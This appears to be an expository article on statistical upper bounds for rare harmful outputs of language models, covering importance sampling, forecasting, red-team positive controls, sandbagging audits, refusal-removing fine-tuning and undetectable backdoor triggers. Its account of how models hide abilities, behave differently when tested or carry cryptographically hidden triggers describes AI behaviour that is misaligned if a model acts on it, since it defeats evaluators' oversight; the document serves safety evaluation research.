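Random testing is impractical for very rare harms. An evaluator who can read a model's token probabilities or change its internal workings can use a few hundred or a few thousand samples to estimate how likely such harms are. But turning that estimate into an upper bound requires an assumption about harmful outputs that nobody has seen.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

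Angell and colleagues first measured how many harmful answers an ordinary test misses. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models without any jailbreak. They generated one fixed answer per request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
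|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to about three quarters of the requests, although it looks almost perfectly safe in the first column. Even when none of 10,000 answers to a request was harmful, the rule of three still allows an elicitation probability of up to 0.03%.

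The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's false alarms can't be that common for every model.

### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it reveals little about probabilities below one in 10,000. Importance sampling draws the answers from a different model, called the proposal, which produces harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Write $P(y)$ for the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to the prompt, and $Q(y)$ for the probability that the proposal gives it. After $n$ answers from the proposal, the estimate of the elicitation probability is

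$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the proposal. In 1,000 samples from the proposal, it appears about ten times. Each appearance has a weight of $10^{-6}/10^{-2} = 10^{-4}$, so the estimate is $10 \times 10^{-4}/1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, which matches the true probability. Sampling from the original model would take about a million answers to produce it once.

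The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can. How much it varies between runs depends on the proposal. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the original model, but sampling from it directly is infeasible.

Angell and colleagues approximate it by steering the original model, which means changing its activations (the numbers its layers pass on) as it runs. The difference between the average activations on 128 harmful prompts and those on 128 harmless prompts gives a direction associated with refusal. Removing part of that direction at every layer makes the model refuse less often.

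Two adjustments, mixing and switching, then bring the proposal closer to the original model. Mixing averages the two models' probabilities for each next token. Switching has the steered model write the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues generate answers with random settings for 10% of the requests. They keep the settings that best fit the harmful answers, weighted by how likely the original model is to give them. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but they resemble the original model's answers less, and a few answers with huge weights can then dominate the estimate.

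This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts. The reduction in samples was largest where the behaviour was rarest. The evaluator needs the model's weights to steer the model.

The comparison with ordinary sampling covers only requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it is good evidence that estimates of about $10^{-4}$ and above are accurate. It doesn't directly check much smaller estimates, such as the $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 mentioned earlier.

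### Why importance sampling doesn't tighten the upper bound

Suppose an evaluator samples $n$ answers from the proposal and none is harmful. To bound the original model's elicitation probability $p$, the evaluator needs to know how much less often the proposal might produce some harmful answers. Let $c$ be a number such that

$$Q(y) \ge c\,P(y) \quad \text{for every harmful answer } y.$$

Adding this up over all harmful answers shows that the proposal produces harm with probability at least $cp$. By the rule of three, that probability is at most about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, so

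$$p \le \frac{3}{cn}.$$

With $c = 100$, a thousand clean samples give an upper bound of 0.003%, which would take 100,000 samples from the original model. (If some answers are harmful, none has a weight above $1/c$, and the evaluator can use standard bounds for averages of limited quantities.)

The evaluator can compute $Q(y)/P(y)$ for each harmful answer they have found, but this doesn't establish that $c$ is 100, because $c$ has to hold for all the other harmful answers too. The lowest ratio found so far can only err by being too high, just as a Lipschitz constant estimated from tests can only err by being too low. Assuming $c = 100$ also limits $p$ before any test is run. The proposal can't produce harm more than 100% of the time, so $cp \le 1$, which means the original model is assumed to answer harmfully at most 1% of the time.

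Mixing guarantees a value of $c$, but a low one. If the evaluator takes a share $a$ of the answers from the original model and the rest from the steered one, then $Q(y)$ is at least $aP(y)$ for every answer, so $c = a$ and the bound is $3/(an)$. With $a = 0.5$, a thousand clean samples give a bound of 0.6%, compared with 0.3% from the original model alone. The bound doubles because half the samples come from the steered model, and those samples can't lower it without an assumption about that model's behavior.

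Angell and colleagues mix at every token instead, which guarantees an even smaller $c$. If the original model has a share $a$ of the mixture at each token, the guaranteed $c$ for an answer of $T$ tokens is only $a^T$. For 100 tokens and $a = 0.5$, $c$ is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Switching to the original model after five tokens raises $c$ to $0.5^5$, or $1/32$, but the bound is still 32 times looser than with ordinary sampling.

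Probabilities add up to 1, so a proposal that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely, and $c$ can't be above 1 for all answers. A gain over ordinary sampling therefore requires knowing that the proposal doesn't make any harmful answer less likely.

Suppose a model gives two kinds of harmful answer. In the first it complies immediately, and in the second it begins with a refusal and then gives the information anyway. Steering against refusal makes the first kind common but the second kind rarer.

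| Kind of harmful answer | Probability in the original model | Probability in the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies immediately | $10^{-6}$ | 0.5 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Refuses, then complies | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 10 |

In 99% of runs, a thousand samples include about 500 answers of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate is then about $10^{-6}$, which is about a hundred times too low, but it looks precise because it rests on 500 harmful answers with equal weights. In the other 1% of runs, one answer of the second kind appears and the estimate jumps to 0.01. The average over many runs is correct, but an evaluator who does one run will almost certainly get the low figure.

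The same estimate does give a lower bound on $p$ without any assumption about $c$. The estimate is never negative and averages at most $p$, so it exceeds $20p$ in at most 5% of runs. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a lower bound at 95% confidence, provided the evaluator fixed the proposal beforehand and didn't pick the highest of several estimates. The evaluator would have to rule out the judge's false alarms separately.

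### Other ways to estimate rare outputs

Research on this problem in language models began with a simpler case, which Wu and Hilton (2024) called low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They built a benchmark with known answers for estimating how often a model's most probable next token is a particular rare one. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python. If the rare token counts as harmful, this frequency is the harm rate for the specified input distribution.

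They found the true probabilities, which ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each distribution. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the rare token more likely. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), needed no example of the rare token. It split the model's last internal activations into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

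Importance sampling was more accurate on this benchmark, but it fails if the search finds no input that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

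*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark but criticised how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, for which the scoring rule is undefined, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for those tokens.

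Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of all activations reach a first level on the way to the rare token, a tenth of those reach a second level, and so on, estimating a probability of $10^{-6}$ takes six steps. At each step, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies at random. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. The method samples from a simplified distribution fitted to the model's activations, and where that distribution's tail was wrong, some estimates were far too low.

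The new method did better on most of the models when underestimates and overestimates were penalized roughly equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because most of its errors were overestimates. A safety evaluator might prefer QLD for that reason, but its estimates aren't upper bounds. They were usually too high on these small models and inputs, but that isn't guaranteed for others.

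Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, moved from single tokens to whole answers. They estimated how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories would produce very hard-to-read text from one fixed opening. Their method starts with one story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours harder text, and repeats this many times. Because the rule is known, they can correct the results to give probabilities for the original model, as in importance sampling.

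For the same number of generated tokens, this method detected probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. Many of the hardest texts were nonsense, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. Because it needs only the model's answers, outsiders could apply the method to a commercial model through an ordinary interface.

Dorman and colleagues report 96% confidence intervals but warn that their true coverage is hard to establish for such rare events. When they doubled the number of steps, some of the estimates for the rarest texts changed by almost 100%, so they describe those estimates as probably of the right order of magnitude. The method works best with a score that rises gradually as the search approaches the rare event, because a verdict of harmful or harmless doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. If one kind of harmful answer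 is hard to reach by small changes from the others, the search can miss it completely, as a steered model can.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

All these methods estimate a probability for one prompt or for one stated distribution of inputs. A company that has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts the highest elicitation probability among a large number of future prompts, assuming they come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

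They use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of them, the Gumbel distribution, describes the score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

where $p$ is a prompt's elicitation probability. The score rises with $p$, and any value of it converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. If the assumption is right, the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds grows in a straight line with $\log n$, once $n$ is large enough. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

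Suppose the line gives a top probability $p$ of $10^{-6}$ for 100 prompts and $10^{-5}$ for 1,000. Using natural logarithms, $-\log p$ falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 1.2. On the same line, each further tenfold increase in prompts divides $-\log p$ by 1.2 again.

| Prompts | $-\log p$ | Score $\psi$ | Top elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000 | 11.51 | −2.44 | $10^{-5}$ |
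| 10,000 | 9.59 | −2.26 | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 100,000 | 8.00 | −2.08 | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer about once in 3,000 attempts. Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the starting values. If the value at 1,000 prompts were $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the forecast would be $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$, nearly four times as high.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. To avoid repeated sampling, they calculated the exact probability that the tested model would respond with one specific harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

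These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses the average and spread of all the prompts' scores, not only the highest ones. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal ones.

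If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The other 72% were each off by at most one order of magnitude, so they contributed at most 0.72 to the average.

The specific sentence is also only one of many ways to give the same information, so its probability can be far below that of a harmful answer in general. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they counted any answer containing a key ingredient or step as harmful. They estimated the probability of such answers by repeatedly sampling from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts for the worst of up to 10,000 prompts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest value in the evaluation as the forecast gave an average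 error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.

Importance sampling could reduce the number of answers such tests need for each prompt. Angell and colleagues tried a simple version of this with their rewritten requests, and accurately predicted the worst of 70% of the requests from the estimates for the other 30%. But they used the share of tested prompts below each level instead of fitting a tail, which makes the predicted chance of exceeding the highest tested value zero.

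### Turning the forecast into an upper bound

A forecast that is too low 34% of the time can't serve as an upper bound. A developer who relied on it for three separate harms would have about a 71% chance of underestimating at least one, if the errors were independent. A 95% upper bound would need to add a margin to the forecast that covers several sources of error.

The worst future prompt is random, so even a perfect line can underestimate it. At $n$ prompts, the line gives the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds on average, and the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds this level is $1 - (1-1/n)^n$, or about 63%. To reduce this chance to 5%, the evaluator has to read the line at about $20n$ prompts instead of $n$. In the example, this raises the estimate for 100,000 prompts from $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$.

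The line is uncertain because it depends on only ten values. Even if the tail has exactly the assumed shape, an unbiased estimate of the slope from ten values has a standard error of at least a third of the slope. If the evaluator makes the slope in the example steeper by two standard errors, the forecast rises to about 1.4%, 40 times the original. Testing more prompts helps because the line then doesn't have to extend as far. In Jones and colleagues' main test, the average error fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude when the evaluation grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts.

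Such margins don't help if the tail has a different shape. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how language models improve predictably with more training. If very high elicitation probabilities are more common than the Gumbel distribution implies, the true values will rise above the line, and the forecast will get worse the further it extends. The ten highest values from 1,000 prompts may show no sign of this. Any errors in the elicitation probabilities also affect the forecast, including those that arise when importance sampling misses a kind of harmful answer. The forecast also doesn't cover attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, because future prompts then come from a different distribution.

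An evaluator could avoid assuming a tail shape by using the errors of past forecasts. Suppose they have forecast 19 other harms and later learned the true values. They find the largest factor by which any of these forecasts was too low, and multiply the new forecast by it. If the new harm is no more likely than any of the other 19 to have the largest shortfall, the result is too low at most one time in 20. Jones and colleagues' 19 substances would be just enough to achieve this error rate. But if the worst of the 19 forecasts was too low by a factor of several thousand, the forecast of $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ would give only the trivial upper bound of 1.

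## What an unsuccessful attack shows

For attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, developers usually rely on failed attacks rather than forecasting. They argue that the system can't cause a certain harm because skilled people tried hard to make it do so and failed. Such a failed search can support an upper bound only if the evaluator knows how close to the maximum the search gets.

### Searches with a proven ratio

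Some search methods are proven to reach at least a fraction $r$ of the true maximum. If such a method returns $v$, the true maximum is at most $v/r$, as with the fraction $\alpha$ in the earlier branch-and-bound search.

Greedy search is the standard example. Suppose an attacker can make up to $k$ changes to a text, chosen from a fixed list, and $f(S)$ is the amount by which a set $S$ of changes raises the harm score. The function $f$ is monotone if adding a change never lowers it. It is submodular if changes have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a change to a set never raises $f$ by more than adding it to a smaller set within that set. Greedy search repeatedly makes whichever change raises the harm score most, until it has made $k$ changes.

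The proof compares greedy search with the best possible set of $k$ changes. At any step, adding that whole set would close the remaining gap in harm between the two. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains from the set's $k$ changes add up to at least the gap, so at least one change would close $1/k$ of it or more, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the maximum increase in harm, which is less than $1/e$ of it. Greedy search therefore has $r = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If it raises harm by 3, no permitted set of changes can raise harm by more than 4.75. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems.

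The results of a particular search often give a tighter bound. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) explains that, for any set of changes already made, the maximum is at most the current value plus the $k$ largest gains still available. For example, with $k = 3$, a current value of 3 and largest remaining gains of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the maximum is at most 3.4. The bound holds for any search method if the function is monotone and submodular. *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Zhang, Tang and Tang, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for problems where the items have different costs and share a budget.

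Lei, Wu and colleagues proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) that attacks on some neural text classifiers have this structure, under simplifying assumptions. There is no such proof for searches for prompts that make a language model cause harm, because the parts of a prompt interact. Two phrases might each be harmless alone but raise the harm score by 10 together. Greedy search for the best pair then finds no gain from adding either phrase first and may return 0, and dividing 0 by 0.63 gives a false upper bound of 0. An extra phrase can also lower harm by making the model refuse.

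A weaker guarantee holds when returns diminish only approximately. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives the fraction as $1 - e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how much of a joint gain the separate gains account for. In the two-phrase example, the separate gains account for none of it, so $\gamma$ and the guaranteed fraction are both 0.

If the judge only returns harmful or harmless, a guarantee with any $r$ above zero would mean that a failed search, which has $v = 0$, proves that no harmful prompt exists. As shown earlier, proving that requires testing every prompt or assuming something about the harm function.

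### Positive controls

Without a proof, an evaluator can measure how well an attack works by running it on a system known to have the behavior being sought, a test called a positive control. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the system under test is only weak evidence that the behavior is absent.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a control for attacks on image classifiers. The researchers slightly modified each network so that every image had an altered version that would fool the network. A competent attack should always succeed against this modified network. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attacks in the original evaluation failed this test. Stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it.

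For language models, Kaur turns the result of a positive control into a measure of evidence. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a whole attack campaign succeeds against a model with the dangerous capability, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable model. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. Measured in bits, where each bit halves the odds, the evidence is

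$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|.$$

With illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. An evaluator who starts from even odds would then put the chance of danger at 10%. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 harmless results to provide as much evidence.

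If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, the campaign succeeds against almost any model, perhaps because the judge counts harmless answers as successes. A failure then provides only 0.58 bits and lowers the chance from 50% to 40%. Five independent failures provide 2.92 bits, still less than one failure of the first campaign. A failure can therefore provide little information even when the campaign has a high success rate on dangerous models.

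The evaluator also has to allow for error in $q_1$. If a procedure succeeded in all ten control runs, $q_1$ could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure formula. At that bound, with $q_0 = 0.1$, a failure provides 1.8 bits of evidence for safety. Setting $q_1$ to 1 would instead make a single failure conclusive proof of safety.

None of this gives an upper bound on the harm score. The calculation only compares two hypotheses, and it assumes that the dangerous capability would be as easy to find in the tested model as in the control. This assumption fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the capability depends on a trigger that no feasible search can find.

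### Why a hundred linked probes are one trial

A tester who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answers to the previous ones, has run only one independent trial, because all the prompts depend on the same person's knowledge and ideas. Suppose one tester in ten doesn't know the technique that would reveal a model's dangerous capability. All of that tester's prompts would fail. The chance that a campaign by a single tester misses the capability is therefore at least 10%, however many prompts the tester sends.

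Kaur counts a second trial only if the evaluator starts again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first attempt. Counting each prompt as a trial worth 3.17 bits would instead give 317 bits for this campaign, which would be overwhelming evidence of safety. Even separate attempts may not be fully independent, because two operators with the same training may have the same blind spots.

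### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Researchers can make positive controls for language models by hiding an ability in them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning the models without the password.

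On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, no matter how many were used, which is a problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people testing it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model rarely found a good solution to reward.

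*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a more realistic test. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify those two. Using prompts and analysis of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

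Training was much better at recovering abilities than at identifying sandbaggers. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to fully restore the abilities of both sandbagging models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. That model's score on a hacking test rose by about 35 percentage points with training but only 13 with the password, so training can evidently add ability as well as reveal it. Training also raised the scores of some honest models, which confused the second team, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound can accept an overestimate. Training the models only to stop refusing recovered none of their hidden abilities.

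In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately overestimate what attackers can do. An evaluator can attack a model's weights even if real attackers can only send prompts, much as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of a Llama model that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. On one version, the best tampering attack raised the score on a test of that knowledge from 26% to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. The best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 28%, which by itself would have suggested that the knowledge was gone.

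The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60, so an evaluator who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper bound on the private attack would have been wrong for the other five. The 65 models came from one original model and only eight forgetting methods, so they are less varied than 65 unrelated models would be. On the original model, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack reached 71%.

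Earlier researchers had concluded that steering a model's activations doesn't recover hidden abilities. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered them without changing the weights, by setting a few activations to the values they take when the model answers honestly instead of pushing them by a fixed amount. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and full performance, about as much as fine-tuning. The earlier failure had therefore shown the limits of only one way of steering.

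The new method needs examples of the model at its best. For the password-locked models, the researchers got these by using the password, which an outside evaluator wouldn't have. The method also recovered only 44% of the gap on one model released by another team, and it failed on models with a defence that disrupts their activations every time they run.

These percentages could serve as $r$ in the earlier formula. If a method raises a new model's score by 10 points, and it always recovers at least 44% of a hidden gap, the gap is at most $10/0.44$, or about 23 points. But 44% is only a low value among a few measurements, and the next model may hide its abilities in a way that the method can barely reverse. The method would then raise the score by almost nothing, and the formula would give a bound near zero even if the gap were large.

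### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download and alter. A developer can't recall such a model after release, so tests of the original version are weak evidence about the worst case. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

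The team trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks from each field, with access to tools such as a web browser. In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused, but it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, the trained model scored one point higher on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two models performed about equally.

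In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. All the models scored 0% on simulated networks unless they received hints, and gpt-oss stayed below o3 on every test. Other ways of improving its performance added at most four percentage points. These figures depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that 367 attempts per problem would let the model solve 75% of professional-level competition problems. They note that that many attempts may be feasible for attackers who search public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter those who need to go unnoticed on live systems.

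Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk beyond that of existing open models, but warned that their results were noisy. They had not fine-tuned the existing models, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do. A small increase over existing models also puts no limit on total risk because, as they point out, a series of small increases can eventually reach a dangerous level.

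The study tested whether fine-tuning improved gpt-oss, which is not a positive control. A positive control would apply the same procedure to a model known to have a dangerous ability that ordinary tests don't reveal, and measure how often the procedure finds it. Without that rate, we can't use Kaur's formula to calculate how much evidence the low scores provide.

### From test scores to a threshold claim

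OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after the fine-tuning. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

To separate measurement from judgement in this conclusion, let $s$ be the fine-tuned model's score, $\Delta$ the most that a better attacker could add, and $T$ the score at which a model would reach High. The conclusion requires

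$$s + \Delta < T.$$

OpenAI measured only $s$.

| Part of the argument in biology | Basis |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model's scores | Measured, with some random error |
| Its position relative to o3 | Measured: mostly lower on internal tests, about equal on SecureBio's |
| o3 is below High | OpenAI's judgement |
| The tests indicate how much a model would help a novice | Judgement, since most of the tasks are harmless substitutes |
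| Attackers could not do much better | Judgement, supported by the methods the team tried |

Wallace and colleagues give reasons why $\Delta$ may be larger than their tests suggest. Their training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and their tools were simple. Further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out might also help an attacker. Project Naptime, described earlier, shows how much can be gained from better tools alone.

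Comparing gpt-oss with o3 avoids putting a number on $T$, but it leaves little room for $\Delta$ in biology. The two models were about equal on SecureBio's tests, so even a small improvement by an attacker would put gpt-oss above o3 there. The conclusion would then depend on how far o3 was below High, which these scores don't show. That distance may have been small, since OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

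## What testing cannot bound

An attack can fail because the dangerous behaviour depends on a trigger, a feature of the input that the attackers did not include. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be about a model with such a trigger. A black-box evaluator can send inputs and read outputs but can't inspect the weights.

The trigger can be something ordinary, such as snow. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is rarely tested in snow, but its owner lives where it snows most days. Let $e$ be the probability that a random test input contains the trigger, and $d$ the probability that a random deployment input does. Srivastava assumes that the evaluator has no inputs from deployment, and that without the trigger the model behaves exactly like a safe one.

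### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one differ only on inputs with the trigger, where the unsafe model causes an average of $L$ more harm on a scale from 0 to 1. ($L$ is no longer a Lipschitz constant.) The unsafe model's average harm per use in deployment is therefore at least $dL$ higher.

With probability $(1-e)^m$, none of $m$ random tests contains the trigger, and both models give the same results. The evaluator then has to report the same estimate for both. The true values are $dL$ apart, so the two errors add up to at least $dL$, and the larger is at least half of that. Srivastava's theorem is that for one of the two models the expected error is at least

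$$\frac{dL}{4}(1-e)^m.$$

The simple argument gives $dL/2$ rather than $dL/4$. Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two because it counts only whether the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but half of all deployment inputs, and always causes the maximum harm, so $e = 10^{-6}$, $d = 0.5$ and $L = 1$. An evaluator who runs 100,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger, and the theorem gives an expected error of at least 0.11. The evaluator would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

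The unsafe model usually passes all 100,000 tests, so any method that gives valid 95% upper bounds for both models must give a bound of at least 0.5 after nearly every clean run. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.00003, but that bound holds only for the test distribution, and the density ratio here is at least 500,000.

A few inputs from deployment would help more than many further tests, because five chosen at random would have a 97% chance of including this trigger.

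### When the evaluator chooses the tests

An evaluator who thought of snow would test in snow. For the adaptive result, Srivastava therefore uses a trigger that no line of reasoning leads to. A function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below $e$ are the triggers. The function comes from a family in which the numbers of the inputs tested so far reveal nothing about the next one. However the evaluator chooses, each new test has probability $e$ of hitting a trigger, and the chance that any of $m$ tests does so is at most $me$. For every testing strategy, some model in this class produces an expected error of at least

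$$\frac{eL}{4}(1-me).$$

With the earlier numbers, that is about 0.0000002. It is small because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. An evaluator who reported a harm rate of zero would be wrong by about one in a million.

The same construction leaves the worst case unbounded. There are $10^{250}$ prompts of 50 tokens, so one in a million of them is $10^{244}$ prompts. Any of these may cause the maximum harm, and the evaluator has at least a 90% chance of missing them all. At a million queries a day, users would send one about once a day.

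### Triggers protected by cryptography

A trigger can be practically impossible to find in testing yet common in deployment if someone who writes the deployment inputs knows a secret key. Srivastava's construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without the key. Each input has two parts, a message and a code, and the model misbehaves when the function turns the code into the message. If both parts are random 256-bit strings, the probability of this is about $10^{-77}$. Someone with the key can calculate the right code for any message, so every input in deployment can contain the trigger. If the function is hard to reverse, no evaluator with a feasible amount of computing can distinguish this model from a safe one appreciably better than by guessing.

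The result holds only if the evaluator can't compute the function even in the easy direction. Otherwise the evaluator could pick any code, compute the matching message and send both. The result therefore doesn't cover an evaluator who extracts the function from the weights. It also requires someone to attach valid codes to the inputs in deployment, so it describes a deployer who means to deceive the evaluator better than a system that goes wrong by accident.

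*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers evaluators with more access. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answer, and sells applicants advice on which digits of their application to alter.

The first construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the weights. Someone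 who reads the weights might notice the checking component, though, because the construction doesn't hide it.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights, but only in networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell whether the network has a backdoor, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard (for one version, the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography). The proof doesn't apply to language models, because developers train every layer of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept.

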